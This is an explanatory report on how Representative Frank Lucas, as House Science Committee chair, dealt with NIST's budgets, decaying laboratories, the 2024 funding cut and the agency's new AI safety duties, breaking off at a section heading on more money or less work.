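# Frank Lucas on NIST's budget, buildings and resources for AI safety work

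## Who Frank Lucas is, what NIST does and who decides its budget

Frank Lucas is a Republican member of the US House of Representatives from Oklahoma who chaired the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the Science Committee) in 2023 and 2024. The committee oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. During those two years, the White House gave NIST a large share of the government's new work on the safety of artificial intelligence, while Congress cut the agency's budget and the agency's laboratories continued to decay. Lucas could influence all of this but had the final say on almost none of it, because different committees in Congress handle an agency's oversight and its funding.

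### Lucas and the Science Committee

Lucas farmed and ranched in western Oklahoma before entering politics and has served in the House since winning a special election in May 1994. He chaired the Agriculture Committee from 2011 to 2015 and has worked on every farm bill since 1996, according to the Office of Congressman Frank Lucas, in *Congressman Lucas Returns to House Agriculture Committee* (2023).

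Lucas was vice chairman of the Science Committee and then, from 2019, its ranking member (the minority party's senior member), according to *Congressional Science Committees Take Shape* (2023) by FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies. He became chairman when Republicans took the House in January 2023. "This is the fun committee," he told News On 6 (2023), an Oklahoma television station, explaining that its business was research that might change people's lives in five, 50 or 150 years.

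The chairmanship lasted one two-year Congress. House Republicans limit how long a member may lead a committee, and Lucas had reached the limit, as COSSA, a group that lobbies for social science research, explained in *119th Congress*. Brian Babin of Texas took over in January 2025. Lucas left the committee and now sits on the Agriculture and Financial Services committees, OK Energy Today reported in *House Science Committee chair elected to succeed Rep. Frank Lucas* (2025). Lucas now chairs the Agriculture subcommittee on conservation, research and biotechnology, the congressman's office announced in *Lucas to Chair Conservation Subcommittee*. That post carries no authority over NIST. Lucas won re-election in November 2026, but Democrats won both chambers of Congress, as Blach (2026) reported in *Oklahoma's influence in Capitol Hill under threat*. The majority party holds the chairs, so Lucas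 will soon lose the subcommittee post.

### NIST and its three accounts

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and renamed it in 1988, when it also gave the agency a broader mission to help American industry compete. About 3,000 people work there, mostly at campuses in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado, alongside some 3,500 visiting researchers, according to a budget history from the Congressional Research Service, *The National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2020). NIST's scientists keep the official US time on atomic clocks, calibrate instruments, and develop test methods for everything from body armor to computer chips.

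NIST is a non-regulatory agency, so it can publish standards but cannot make private companies follow them. Its cybersecurity rules do bind federal agencies. Lucas has treated NIST's lack of authority over companies as a strength, arguing that they trust the agency because of its record of reliable work.

NIST's budget is divided into three accounts. Scientific and Technical Research and Services, the research account, pays for the laboratories, including all the work on AI. Industrial Technology Services pays mostly for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers in all 50 states and Puerto Rico that advise small manufacturers. Very little of that money reaches NIST's own scientists. Construction of Research Facilities, the construction account, pays for new buildings, renovation, major repairs and routine upkeep, including the salaries of maintenance staff.

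For fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress gave NIST $1,847.1 million, up from $1,157.0 million the year before. But that total is misleading because $663.2 million of it was earmarks, money that members of Congress direct to named outside projects. Without earmarks, the total was $1,183.9 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* by Gates and Szakal (2026), two NIST officials, and funding for the laboratory programs fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

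### How a NIST budget comes about

Work on a budget starts more than a year before the money is available. According to Gates and Szakal, in June 2026 NIST was spending its 2026 money, Congress was debating the 2027 budget, and officials were starting on 2028. NIST sends its draft to the Department of Commerce, which adjusts it to fit the department's priorities. The White House budget office then adjusts it to fit the president's priorities. The result is the president's budget request, which has no legal force.

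Congress acts on NIST's budget through two kinds of law. An authorization creates or renews a program and usually limits how much Congress may spend on it, but provides no money. The Science Committee writes authorizations for NIST. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees write appropriations, which provide the money for a given fiscal year.

Appropriations can fall far short of the amounts Congress authorizes. In 2007 Congress passed the America COMPETES Act, with spending ceilings that would have doubled NIST's research and construction accounts in seven years. In 2010 it extended the schedule to eleven years. Appropriators never kept up with either schedule, and the ceilings lapsed at the end of fiscal year 2013. The Congressional Research Service found that the two accounts grew by 42.3% between 2006 and 2016. A 2014 law allowed the Department of Energy to transfer up to $250 million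 to NIST for manufacturing institutes, but five years later the department had transferred nothing. Lucas's own main bill as ranking member, the Securing American Leadership in Science and Technology Act, is also an authorizing bill, so it could permit higher spending but not provide the money. The House Science Committee (2020) nonetheless announced that the bill would "double funding for basic research".

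Congress funds NIST through a yearly bill for Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies, which also covers the Census Bureau, the patent office and the weather and ocean agency (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, 2026). The appropriators who draft the bill have a fixed total to divide, so more for NIST means less for other agencies. They also attach written instructions on how to divide the money within each account. The two chambers settle their differences, both vote on the result, and the president signs it. Congress often misses the 1 October deadline and passes a stopgap bill to keep agencies running. In 2026 the House passed one to last until 11 December (Burnette, *GT Thompson Asks to Extend House Ag Leadership Role*, 2026).

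A Science Committee chairman therefore has many ways to put pressure on NIST but few ways to get it money. The chairman decides which hearings to hold and can summon NIST's director to them. Members send written questions afterwards, and the committee prints the answers. The chairman can also draft authorizing bills, write public letters to the agency, and lobby the appropriators like anyone else, but has only one of 435 votes on the final spending bill. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the committee during Lucas's chairmanship, said at a hearing in May 2023 that "we don't do the appropriations", but argued that the committee should still speak up for NIST's buildings. The exchange is in the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Budget Proposal* (2024).

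### The April 2019 hearing

The budget for fiscal year 2020 went through all of these steps, and Lucas commented on it near the start. Donald Trump was president and Democrats controlled the House. On 9 April 2019, a Science Committee subcommittee questioned Walter Copan, then NIST's director, about a White House request to cut the agency's budget by 30%, from $985.5 million to $686.8 million.

| Account | FY2019 enacted | FY2020 request | FY2020 enacted |
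|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $724.5m | $611.7m | $754.0m |
| Industrial Technology Services | $155.0m | $15.2m | $162.0m |
| Construction | $106.0m | $59.9m | $118.0m |
| **Total** | **$985.5m** | **$686.8m** | **$1,034.0m** |

Nearly half of the proposed saving came from ending federal money for the manufacturing centers. The research cut would still have eliminated about 400 jobs, including about 17% of NIST's scientists and engineers, according to the committee staff's briefing paper for the hearing, printed in the House Science Committee's *A Review of the National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2019). In one of the few increases, the White House wanted to raise AI funding by $8 million, to $24 million, while cutting the wider computing and communications program that included it by 41%.

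The Congressional Research Service reported a cut of only 1.1%, because the Congressional Budget Office had included $288 million from a proposed new fund in its count of the White House's request. The fund, run by the government's property agency, would have paid that money up front to renovate the main laboratory building in Boulder, and NIST would have repaid it over 15 years. But the fund did not exist, and the committee's staff thought the appropriators were unlikely to agree to it. The staff were right, so 30% is the fairer figure for the cut the White House proposed.

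Lucas opened by praising NIST, telling the subcommittee that its clocks keep GPS working and that its research had helped Oklahomans build against tornadoes. He welcomed the extra money for quantum science, microelectronics and AI. He said the challenge was to keep America ahead in science "while being able to balance the government's budget", and that the request was only a beginning, since "the President proposes but Congress decides how much will be funded". The prepared text, Lucas's *Opening Statement of Science Committee Ranking Member Frank Lucas* (2019), differs by only a few words. Lucas did not mention the size of the cut, the layoffs or the manufacturing centers in either version. He also spoke of NIST's "world-class scientists and facilities", although the hearing's briefing paper rated more than half the floor space on both campuses as poor to critical.

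The Democrats were much blunter. Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas, who chaired the full committee, called the request "myopic and harmful" and accused the administration of being devoted to "cut, cut, cut" without considering the consequences. Haley Stevens of Michigan, who chaired the subcommittee, warned of "irreversible damage to our Nation". She also said the request "may be one of the more callous examples" of the administration's approach to budgets, but the written version says it "may not be one of the most callous examples", so perhaps that quotation should not be relied on. FedScoop reported in *Lawmakers question proposed budget cuts, layoffs at NIST* that Copan could not explain what analysis lay behind the choices.

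Party surely explains some of the difference in tone, since Lucas was talking about a Republican president's budget. But his prediction was also safe. The White House had asked Congress to stop funding the manufacturing centers in each of the two previous years, and Congress had refused. *FY20 Appropriations Bills* (Ambrose, 2019) reports that by October 2019 appropriators in both chambers had rejected the 30% cut and proposed increases of about 5%. In December the House passed the year's two spending bills, by 280 to 138 and 297 to 120, according to *Spending Deal Buoys Science Agency Budgets* (Thomas, Ambrose and Schwarber, 2019).

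NIST received $1,034.0 million, 4.9% more than the year before and about 50% more than the White House had requested. Congress kept the manufacturing centers and raised their funding to $146 million. It rejected the Boulder fund and told NIST to spend $43 million from the construction account on the building instead. Congress also approved the full $8 million for AI, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Final FY20 Appropriations* (2020). As Lucas had said it would, Congress made the decision, but it was members of the Appropriations Committees who made it, and nothing in the record suggests that the April hearing changed their minds.

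### How NIST came to work on AI

NIST's scientists were already testing AI systems in 2019, including those for language processing and image recognition, and studying how to measure whether a system is secure, reliable and explainable. NIST became prominent in AI policy because the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which came from the Science Committee, required it to write a voluntary guide to the risks of AI. The act became law in January 2021 as part of the yearly defense bill. NIST published the guide, called the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023, the month Lucas became the committee's chair. It is meant to help any organization that builds or uses AI identify and manage the ways a system might do harm.

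At the May 2023 hearing Lucas commended NIST for the "transparent, bottom-up approach" it had taken to writing the framework, and called the work especially important now that AI was "growing by leaps and bounds". Lofgren praised the work too, but worried that voluntary guidance would come too late for an industry moving so fast. In a written statement in the House Science Committee record, Lofgren added that NIST had done the job "with limited resources and only a handful of staff".

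The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had also made NIST responsible for handing out most of $50 billion in support for the semiconductor industry, which Lucas called "quite the bump" for an agency of its size. NIST could not spend that money on AI testing or laboratory repairs.

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden gave NIST more work by signing Executive Order 14110. It directed the agency to write guidelines for testing advanced AI models and a companion to the framework that covered generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Days later the Commerce Department announced that NIST would house a new AI Safety Institute to do much of this work. (Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that June the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.) A president can assign work by executive order but cannot appropriate money that way, so NIST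 had to start the institute with the funds it already had, a few months before Congress cut its budget for 2024.

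## The condition of NIST's laboratories and what Lucas asked about them

NIST's laboratories were in poor condition long before the agency took on its new AI work. Most buildings on the Gaithersburg campus date from the early to mid-1960s, and the Boulder campus is older. NIST's facilities chief explained in Physics Today's *Urgent measures are needed to shore up NIST’s crumbling facilities* that complex research buildings have a design life of about 30 years.

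Congress ordered, and NIST sponsored, an outside study of the problem, according to Nextgov's *NIST Facilities ‘Well Overdue’ for Modernization, Report Says* (2023). The National Academies published the results that February as *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs of the National Institute* (2023). The study included tours of both campuses and found that 63% of the research facilities and 69% of the others fell short of the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition.

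### How a failing building spoils a measurement

To measure something very precisely, a scientist has to isolate one property and keep everything else constant. If the room warms up, lasers drift and parts change size. If the humidity changes, light takes a slightly different path through the air. The scientist then has to accept a less certain result or recalibrate the instruments and start again.

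Poor control of temperature and humidity has slowed research at NIST's laboratories in Boulder and Gaithersburg. A Boulder laboratory makes sensors that identify nuclear materials, and static electricity in the dry winter air kept destroying them during packaging. The National Academies found that the team lost three months before it brought in home humidifiers. In Gaithersburg, a robotic biology laboratory dispenses tiny droplets in a room where the temperature ranges from 20 to 25°C over the year and the relative humidity from 20% to 70%. The droplets vary too, and staff estimated that the research was going about four times slower than they had expected.

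Some measurements run for weeks, and even a brief power fault can wipe out the data. Boulder's quantum computing group needed two weeks to reset an experiment after one glitch. When storms threatened, its members spent the night in the laboratory so they could shut the equipment down safely. NIST counted 20 outages or surges at Boulder between August 2019 and April 2020, and estimated the losses at $9 million and 47,000 hours of researchers' time. Outages also destroyed an electron microscope worth $6 million, according to *Study sounds alarm on decaying NIST facilities* (Thomas, 2023).

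A roof in Boulder leaked onto another microscope. Technicians spent six months on repairs that seemed to work, but hidden corrosion then started a fire in the high-voltage circuits that destroyed it. NIST had not bought a replacement, which would have cost $2.5 million.

Old pipes also threaten NIST's newer buildings. In 2018 a 1960s water main broke in Gaithersburg during heavy rain, and more than a meter of water built up behind the shielded walls of a laboratory completed in 2003. The room held a Kibble balance, an instrument that helped scientists redefine the kilogram. The walls buckled, the experiment stopped for over a year, and the uncertainty of its measurements doubled because NIST could not repair the system that protected the balance from vibration.

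Most of these losses were in physical measurement, but some were in computer testing. Electrical maintenance in Gaithersburg took operations offline for a month each year, which halted NIST's tests of facial recognition software. NIST had also made its facilities office responsible for the computer network and its backlog of repairs without giving the office more money.

Researchers told the National Academies that bad facilities reduced their productivity by 10% to 40%, most often by about 20%. These estimates come from people who wanted better laboratories, so the list of wrecked instruments is stronger evidence. Eric Dillinger, a member of the study committee, nonetheless advised NIST to lead with the productivity loss when it asked for money. He said neglecting the buildings would have been "a great investment strategy" if the research hadn't suffered.

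Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, could not use the director's office. Thomas reported that Locascio told NIST's outside advisers in February 2023, "I'm camping out in different places because the entire building is basically shut down." The building was supposed to hold about 500 people.

In March 2024 the Washington Post described black mold, repeated blackouts, unreliable internet, leaks and floods on the two campuses, according to a summary by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Post had interviewed more than a dozen people, including current and former employees and Biden administration officials, some anonymously. The National Academies had documented similar leaks, floods and blackouts a year earlier.

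### How large the repair backlog is

Estimates put NIST's deferred maintenance backlog at $300 million in 2019, $775 million in 2020 and over $1.1 billion in fiscal year 2023. Together, these figures suggest that the backlog nearly quadrupled in four years, but they are hard to compare.

That is probably wrong, because other figures from the same period don't fit. In May 2021 House appropriators questioned the commerce secretary about a $500 million backlog. This was well below the 2020 figure, but NIST had nowhere near enough repair money to explain the drop. When the National Academies study came out, one of its authors put the backlog at $834 million, according to Federal News Network's *Leaky roofs, power outages are symptoms of deferred maintenance at NIST*, but a chapter of the study puts it at $1.5 billion in 2022 dollars. The National Academies also found that the backlog had doubled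 since 2001, a much slower rise.

The most likely explanation is that people were counting different things. Federal guidance defines repair needs as the cost of restoring a building to its originally intended capacity. NIST's own method also includes some safety, environmental and accessibility problems. Neither covers full modernization, which many of the laboratories need. One chemical analysis laboratory in Gaithersburg still has its temperature controls from 1966, which cannot handle the heat from instruments running around the clock. Even if NIST fully restored those controls, the room would still overheat. The backlog is certainly large and has grown, but these figures cannot show how fast.

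### What repairs would cost and what Congress provided

NIST's facilities office drafted a 12-year recovery plan in 2022, and the National Academies endorsed it on condition that NIST refine the scope and costs. The plan has two parts, which the authors thought NIST had to fund together.

| Type of work | Each year | Over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Major renovation and new buildings | $300–400m | $3.6–4.8bn |
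| Maintenance and smaller repairs, to halt the decay | $120–150m | $1.4–1.8bn |
| **Total** | **$420–550m** | **$5.0–6.6bn** |

The bottom of that range is too low to pay for the plan. Even at the higher rate, 12 years of funding would not cover the major projects alone, which total $5.125 billion, and NIST's schedule left $1.2 billion of the work until after 2033. The plan also assumed no inflation in 2023 or 2024 and 3% a year after that, while the construction industry was forecasting 8% to 25%. But about a quarter of the money for major projects would go toward expanding the campuses rather than making up for past neglect.

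Congress has never provided close to $420 million a year for NIST's own buildings. It cut the construction account by about a third in fiscal year 2021, to $80 million. For 2022, the White House requested $140 million and Congress enacted $206 million. But $126 million of the enacted amount was earmarked for seven outside projects, so NIST again had $80 million for its own buildings.

Routine upkeep took $56.3 million of the 2022 money. The National Academies calculated that this left 25% less for renovation and the backlog than NIST had in 2002, adjusted for inflation. But they made a subtraction error, getting a remainder of $33.7 million instead of $23.7 million, so the fall was about 47%.

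The White House requested $120.3 million for the account for 2023. Congress provided $462 million, but about 70% of that was for outside projects, mostly at universities. NIST kept $130 million for maintenance and got nothing for new construction on its campuses. Thomas reported that NIST also had to manage the grants for the outside projects without extra money for overhead.

The White House then asked for much more, but its requests of $262.1 million for 2024 and about $311 million for 2025 were still only 62% and 74% of the plan's minimum. Congress provided no money for major renovations in either year, and in 2025 NIST had $87 million for its buildings, just over a quarter of the request.

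### What Lucas asked

Lucas had been chairman for about a month when the National Academies published the study. Physics Today had reported that the problems were expected to come up at the committee's May 2023 hearing on NIST's budget, but they barely did. Lucas's opening statement covered semiconductors, AI, manufacturing and supply chains. He asked Locascio whether a White House document on AI conflicted with NIST's framework, and whether chip companies should have to provide childcare. The House Science Committee's transcript shows that he did not mention the buildings during the spoken hearing.

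Lofgren's opening statement described "leaking roofs and exploding pipes" and equipment worth millions of dollars ruined. The written version welcomed the White House's plan to double NIST's construction funding. Locascio explained the $262.1 million request and quoted the study's finding that many of NIST's facilities "are no longer world class". Lucas had called the facilities world-class in 2019. Near the end, Stevens spoke of buildings "falling apart" and incorrectly said the subject had already come up in questions. No member asked Locascio directly how NIST would pay for the repairs.

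In January 2024 another National Academies panel found that the physics laboratories in Boulder needed hundreds of millions of dollars for repairs and modernization, according to *Decaying Facilities Threaten NIST’s Physics Labs, Panel Finds* (Taylor, 2024).

Lucas raised the subject in a written question after the committee's next NIST hearing, in May 2024. He cited the 2023 study and warned of "risks of catastrophic failure of entire laboratory buildings". He gave the cost as $5 billion to $6.6 billion over 12 years, along with the two yearly amounts, and asked for NIST's plan "to make these critical investments".

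The warning was strong but had some basis. The National Academies described catastrophic failures of pipes and steam lines, including a steam explosion in Gaithersburg in the summer of 2020 that hurt no one only because nobody was nearby. Lucas also put the full price on the record without disputing it. But his question said that NIST "must spend" these sums, and NIST can spend only what Congress appropriates. The study blamed the decay on more than 20 years of inadequate funding and concluded that only senior leaders in Congress and the administration could fix it.

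NIST made much the same point in its answer. It had about $2.5 billion of projects that it could start over the next several years "should funding become available". The first was the final phase of modernizing the radiation physics building, which would cost $178 million and was also "contingent on congressional appropriation". The building had deteriorated so badly that NIST had stopped some of the calibrations that help protect 4 million American radiation workers. The rest of the 2025 request, $133.2 million, was for maintenance and repairs, including safety rails on roofs and the first phases of work on Gaithersburg's central utility plant and underground pipes.

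The radiation building also shows how quickly the recovery plan's cost estimates went out of date. In 2022 NIST estimated that modernizing the building would cost $130 million. Two years later it wanted $178 million for the last phase alone.

### Construction money and repairs since 2025

NIST's position has improved a little. Congress raised the money for its buildings from $87 million in 2025 to $128 million in 2026, according to a presentation by the agency's acting head of management resources (Vanek, 2026, *NIST Facilities and Boulder Campus Wildfire Preparedness*). Routine maintenance takes $53 million in both years, so the money left for the backlog more than doubled, from $34 million to $75 million. NIST planned to spend $48 million of that on its highest-risk projects and $27 million on the Gaithersburg utility plant and on cooling equipment in Boulder. Congress had not settled the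 2027 amount when the House passed its latest stopgap bill.

Vanek described the 2026 money as in line with the $120–150 million a year that the National Academies recommended for maintenance. That description is generous, because the recommendation was in 2022 dollars and the National Academies thought even $150 million might be too little. Vanek also gave a new backlog figure of $678 million, but this covers only the first wave of "mission-critical" projects, so it does not mean that the total has fallen since 2023. At $75 million a year, that first wave would take about nine years, assuming that prices stay the same and nothing else breaks.

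NIST still has no money for major renovations. Vanek wrote that it last received any in 2018, although Congress directed $43 million to the main Boulder laboratory building in the 2020 budget. In March 2026 the radiation physics building was still behind the utility plant in line for renovation funding.

NIST's research reactor, which produces neutrons for studying materials, has also deteriorated with age. The US has only one other major neutron science center. NIST got permission to restart the reactor in 2023 after a cleanup, but fuel debris remained inside, and in 2024 the agency decided to shut it down for a second cleanup. Staff then found corrosion and faulty welding in a shielding plug, and twelve ventilation valves needed refurbishing. Workers had finished those repairs by March 2026, when the reactor's director expected experiments to resume that summer. Fewer instruments would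 be available because budget cuts had closed five.

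## The 2024 budget cut and Lucas's response

Congress settled NIST's fiscal year 2024 budget in March 2024, more than five months late. The agency's total fell to $1.46 billion, which FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases* reported as a cut of nearly 12%. In Nextgov's *NIST's emerging tech work will be 'very difficult' without sustained funding*, Lofgren called the cut "devastating" and put it at 10%. *Many Science Agencies Cut in Final FY24 Budget* (Ambrose, 2024) put it at 8%. A University of Colorado budget summary listed a 13.3% increase for NIST's research account. All four figures are correct and differ because they count different things.

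### Why reports of the cut differ

The numbers below come from NIST's appropriations summary (2024), except the $27 million of one-time money for 2023, which comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *FY 2024 CHIPS and Science Appropriations Update* (2023).

| What the figure counts | FY2023 | FY2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget, with the one-time money | $1,654.3m | $1,460.0m | −11.7% |
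| Whole budget | $1,627.3m | $1,460.0m | −10.3% |
| Budget without earmarks, with the one-time money | $1,259.5m | $1,157.0m | −8.1% |
| Budget without earmarks | $1,232.5m | $1,157.0m | −6.1% |
| Research account without earmarks | $890.5m | $857.2m | −3.7% |
| Research account with earmarks | $953.0m | $1,080.0m | +13.3% |

FedScoop and Ambrose do not mention the one-time money, but adding it to the 2023 budget reproduces both their percentages, so they almost certainly included it.

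More than half of the $167.3 million drop in NIST's total came from earmarks, which fell from $394.8 million to $303.0 million. NIST's own programs lost $75.5 million, of which $33.3 million came from research and the rest from building repairs. The best single figure for the cut to NIST's regular work is therefore about 6%. Lofgren later overstated it as a "10 percent cut to NIST programs".

Within the research account, earmarks more than tripled, from $62.5 million to $222.8 million, while the money for NIST's own research fell. Defenders of the budget could therefore say that Congress had raised research funding by 13.3%. Ambrose explains that Congress has used NIST's budget to pay for many science-related earmarks since it revived the practice in 2021. According to Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024), senators alone put in $218 million for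 2024 for things like university equipment and outside research centers.

A Senate Republican aide made a better argument to FedScoop, that the research account had received a large increase in 2023 and was still above its 2022 level. Even without earmarks, the 2024 amount was 5.5% higher than the 2022 amount of $812.4 million, and the cut reversed a little over two-fifths of the previous year's increase. But these figures aren't adjusted for inflation, which had raised NIST's costs in the meantime.

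### What Lucas and the Democrats said

Lucas told FedScoop that, as a supporter of science and technology, he was "disappointed in these funding levels". He said that "in our current fiscal environment we have to make difficult decisions", and that the "bipartisan, bicameral agreement" reflected this. The challenge now, he said, was to keep American science advancing with less money. This statement was franker than his 2019 one, which did not mention the size of the proposed cut. But he did not oppose the agreement or blame anyone for it.

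The committee's Democrats blamed Republicans for the cuts. Lofgren said that "extreme MAGA Republicans" and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, had forced Congress to choose between the cuts and a government shutdown, and had handed America's competitive edge to China "on a silver platter". Stevens called the cuts a "self-inflicted wound" and said the losses were "solely in the hands of Republicans who pushed for these cuts".

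### How they voted

The House approved the spending package on 6 March 2024 by 339 votes to 85. Lucas, Lofgren and Stevens all voted for it (Congressional Record, 2024). Republicans cast all but two of the votes against it. The package covered many agencies besides NIST, and defeating it would have risked a shutdown without getting NIST any more money, so little can be inferred from this vote about what any of the three thought NIST deserved.

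Lucas's votes in spring 2023 are more informative. The government was approaching its debt limit, the legal ceiling on federal borrowing, and House Republicans refused to raise it without spending cuts. In April Lucas voted for their opening offer, the Limit, Save, Grow Act, which would have raised the limit by $1.5 trillion and made $4.8 trillion in cuts. It passed 217 to 215 with the support of all five Oklahoma House members, according to The McCarville Report's *Oklahoma U.S. House Delegation Supports Limit, Save, Grow Act*.

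The compromise became law as the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which raised the debt limit and capped discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. It set separate caps for defense and non-defense spending in 2024 and 2025. Together with a verbal side agreement, the law kept total non-defense spending roughly flat in 2024 and allowed it to grow by 1% in 2025 (Ambrose, 2024, *Science Agencies Squeezed Under Budget Caps for FY24 and FY25*).

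The House passed the act on 31 May 2023 by 314 to 117, with more Democrats than Republicans in favor. Lucas, Lofgren and Stevens all voted for it, according to the Clerk of the House's *Roll Call 243* (2023). Lucas praised its "significant spending cuts" and called it a step toward putting "our fiscal house in order", in a statement reprinted in the Oklahoma Farm Report's *Lucas Statement on Avoiding Default on Debt, Common-Sense Return to Fiscal Responsibility* (2023). Two of Oklahoma's five House members voted no, and one of them, Josh Brecheen, complained that the deal contained only about 1% of the first-year cuts in the April bill, according to Muskogee Politico's *Oklahoma delegation splits on debt ceiling increase vote* (2023).

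In March 2024, Lucas regretted a "fiscal environment" that he had voted for and welcomed nine months earlier. The April bill would probably have put more pressure on science budgets if it had become law.

Stevens was right that House Republicans had demanded the caps, but "solely" was an overstatement because Democrats, who controlled the Senate and the White House, accepted the deal. The caps also set no figure for NIST. Appropriators working within the same limits gave the Department of Energy's Office of Science 1.7% more for 2024, so they could have protected NIST by taking the money from elsewhere.

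### What the CHIPS and Science Act promised

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 was supposed to make NIST's budget grow, but for NIST's regular programs it only authorized higher spending. Lucas helped write the research sections and argued for the bill before the House Rules Committee the night before the vote, but then voted against it.

Lucas explained the reversal to News On 6 (2022). Hours after the Senate passed the semiconductor bill, its Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, announced a deal on a separate package of climate, health and tax measures. Republicans believed the Democrats had promised not to pursue that package if the semiconductor bill went ahead. Democrats denied this. House Republican leaders told their members to vote no, and Lucas, who was managing the debate for his party, did so. "Regrettably -- and it's more regrettably than you can possibly imagine," he told the House.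 The bill still passed by 243 to 187, with 24 Republicans in favor, Good Morning America reported. One of them was Tom Cole, from the district next to Lucas's.

His no vote did not hurt NIST because the bill passed anyway, and he said afterwards that he was glad it had. He said he had stayed loyal to his party partly because he expected to chair the Science Committee in the next Congress, where he would have to persuade the appropriators "that the monies that are authorized actually be spent".

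Congress gave NIST less than the CHIPS and Science Act authorized. The act authorized about $1.55 billion for 2023, and the Federation of American Scientists calculated that Congress provided 19% less than that, excluding earmarks. For 2024, the act authorized $1.65 billion and NIST received $1.46 billion, a shortfall of about 12%, or 30% excluding earmarks. The authorized amount rises to $2.28 billion in 2027. Most of the authorized growth was for manufacturing programs, so even full funding would have helped the laboratories less than the totals suggest.

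In NIST's *President's FY 2024 Budget Request To Congress*, the White House had asked for $1,632.0 million, almost the same as NIST's total for 2023. But the request contained no earmarks, so it would have increased the money for NIST's own programs by about a third.

Other science agencies also received less than the act authorized. According to FAS's *The Untold Story of the CHIPS and Science Act*, the act authorized $26.8 billion in 2024 for NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Office of Science together, and Congress provided about $8 billion less. Ambrose attributes the earlier failure to meet the America COMPETES targets to similar spending caps, which followed a 2011 fight over the debt limit and lasted a decade. Lucas may well have lobbied the appropriators in private, as he had said he would, but his vote for the 2023 caps had made it harder for them to provide the money.

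### What NIST cut

NIST had less than seven months of the fiscal year left when the budget became law. It had been paying salaries since October and had already committed much of its other money. NIST told the Science Committee in written answers that the savings therefore had to come from grants, contracts and travel it had not yet committed to. It was also trying to protect work that Congress had named as a priority, including emerging technologies, so it could cut only a few programs. Grants and similar awards accounted for $12.3 million of the $33 million reduction in research.

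One of them was for the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence, a group of universities led by Iowa State that develops statistical methods for judging forensic evidence. This work became more urgent after a 2009 National Academy of Sciences report found that many techniques commonly used in courtrooms had never been rigorously tested. NIST had funded the center for nine years and planned to provide $3.8 million for a tenth, but canceled that funding as the center was preparing to bring its tools to working forensic experts. NIST said the decision was "solely due to budgetary reductions" and had nothing to do with the center's performance. NIST scientists would continue to advise the center, but the agency would no longer fund it.

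By May 2024, when Locascio testified to the committee, NIST had not laid off permanent staff, but it had stopped hiring. Axios reported that it had also let go of students and postdoctoral researchers working on standards for electric vehicles and for clinical and biological measurements. Locascio said the cut had "put a big halt on the momentum" in several critical areas (FedScoop, *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through*, 2024). At the same hearing, Lucas described NIST's resources as "spread exceptionally thin" (Taylor, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*, 2024).

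### The vulnerability database

Lucas's written questions after the hearing included two about the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public catalog of known security flaws in software and hardware. NIST's staff add details to each newly reported flaw in a standard format that computers can read. Companies' security tools use those details to find out which of their systems need repairs. When the staff fall behind, new flaws still get reported, but the tools have fewer details to use.

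In February 2024 NIST scaled back this processing, and thousands of flaws went unprocessed. The slowdown began before Congress passed the 2024 budget in March, so the budget cut cannot have caused it. Lofgren blamed the stopgap bills that had funded NIST since October.

Lucas called the backlog "crippling". He asked how NIST planned to move resources to the database and how much the 2025 budget request would provide for it. NIST answered that after the 2024 budget passed, it had made available up to $8.5 million a year and hired a contractor to help. The 2025 request would continue that level of funding. NIST was confident it could return to its earlier processing speed, but it did not say when it would clear the backlog.

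Lucas had not asked where the money to rescue the database came from, but Lofgren asked how the rescue had affected NIST's other security work. According to the answers she received, the money came from the research budget that Congress had just cut. NIST scaled back its standards and testing for the identity cards that federal employees and military personnel use, limited its grants to universities, and sent fewer people to meetings where engineers negotiate technical standards.

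The sums are small next to a research account of $857 million, but if the whole $8.5 million was new money for the database, NIST's other research lost about $42 million instead of $33 million. NIST said it was still assessing the damage to its cybersecurity research.

### NIST's budget and staff since 2024

For fiscal year 2025 the White House requested just under $1.5 billion for NIST, which would have been a small increase on 2024. Nextgov described the request as a decrease of nearly 8% from the current year, but that figure is right only if the comparison is with 2023. Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee wanted to cut NIST by 6% instead. When Lofgren asked whether that would mean losing staff, Locascio said NIST would "have to consider that".

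The 6% cut did not happen. NIST's own programs received the same amount in 2025 as in 2024. The agency's total fell by 21% in 2025 because there were no earmarks, then rose by 60% in 2026 when they returned. NIST's own programs got slightly more in 2026, but all of that increase went to buildings. Excluding earmarks, the research account was 5% smaller in 2026 than in 2023, before adjusting for inflation.

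In February 2025, after Trump returned to office and began cutting staff across the government, NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, Axios' *Scoop* reported, citing unnamed sources. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers, 57% of the staff handling semiconductor incentives and 67% of those working on semiconductor research and development. These were plans, so the number who left may have been different. The planned dismissals had little to do with the 2024 budget, because the administration was targeting employees still on probation, who are easier to dismiss, and Congress had paid for the semiconductor work separately.

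Congress left its decisions on science spending for 2027 to the session after the November 2026 election, the American Institute of Physics reported.

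## New AI duties and the money to carry them out

When Locascio came before the Science Committee on 22 May 2024, NIST had less money than a year earlier and far more AI work. In his prepared remarks, *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas* (2024), Lucas first welcomed the White House's confidence in NIST's expertise. But he said that "while mighty, NIST is a small agency" and that its resources were "spread exceptionally thin". He feared that the new duties in Biden's executive order would take attention away from the agency's core programs, and he worried about the order's short deadlines because NIST "can't afford to fumble".

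### More money or less work

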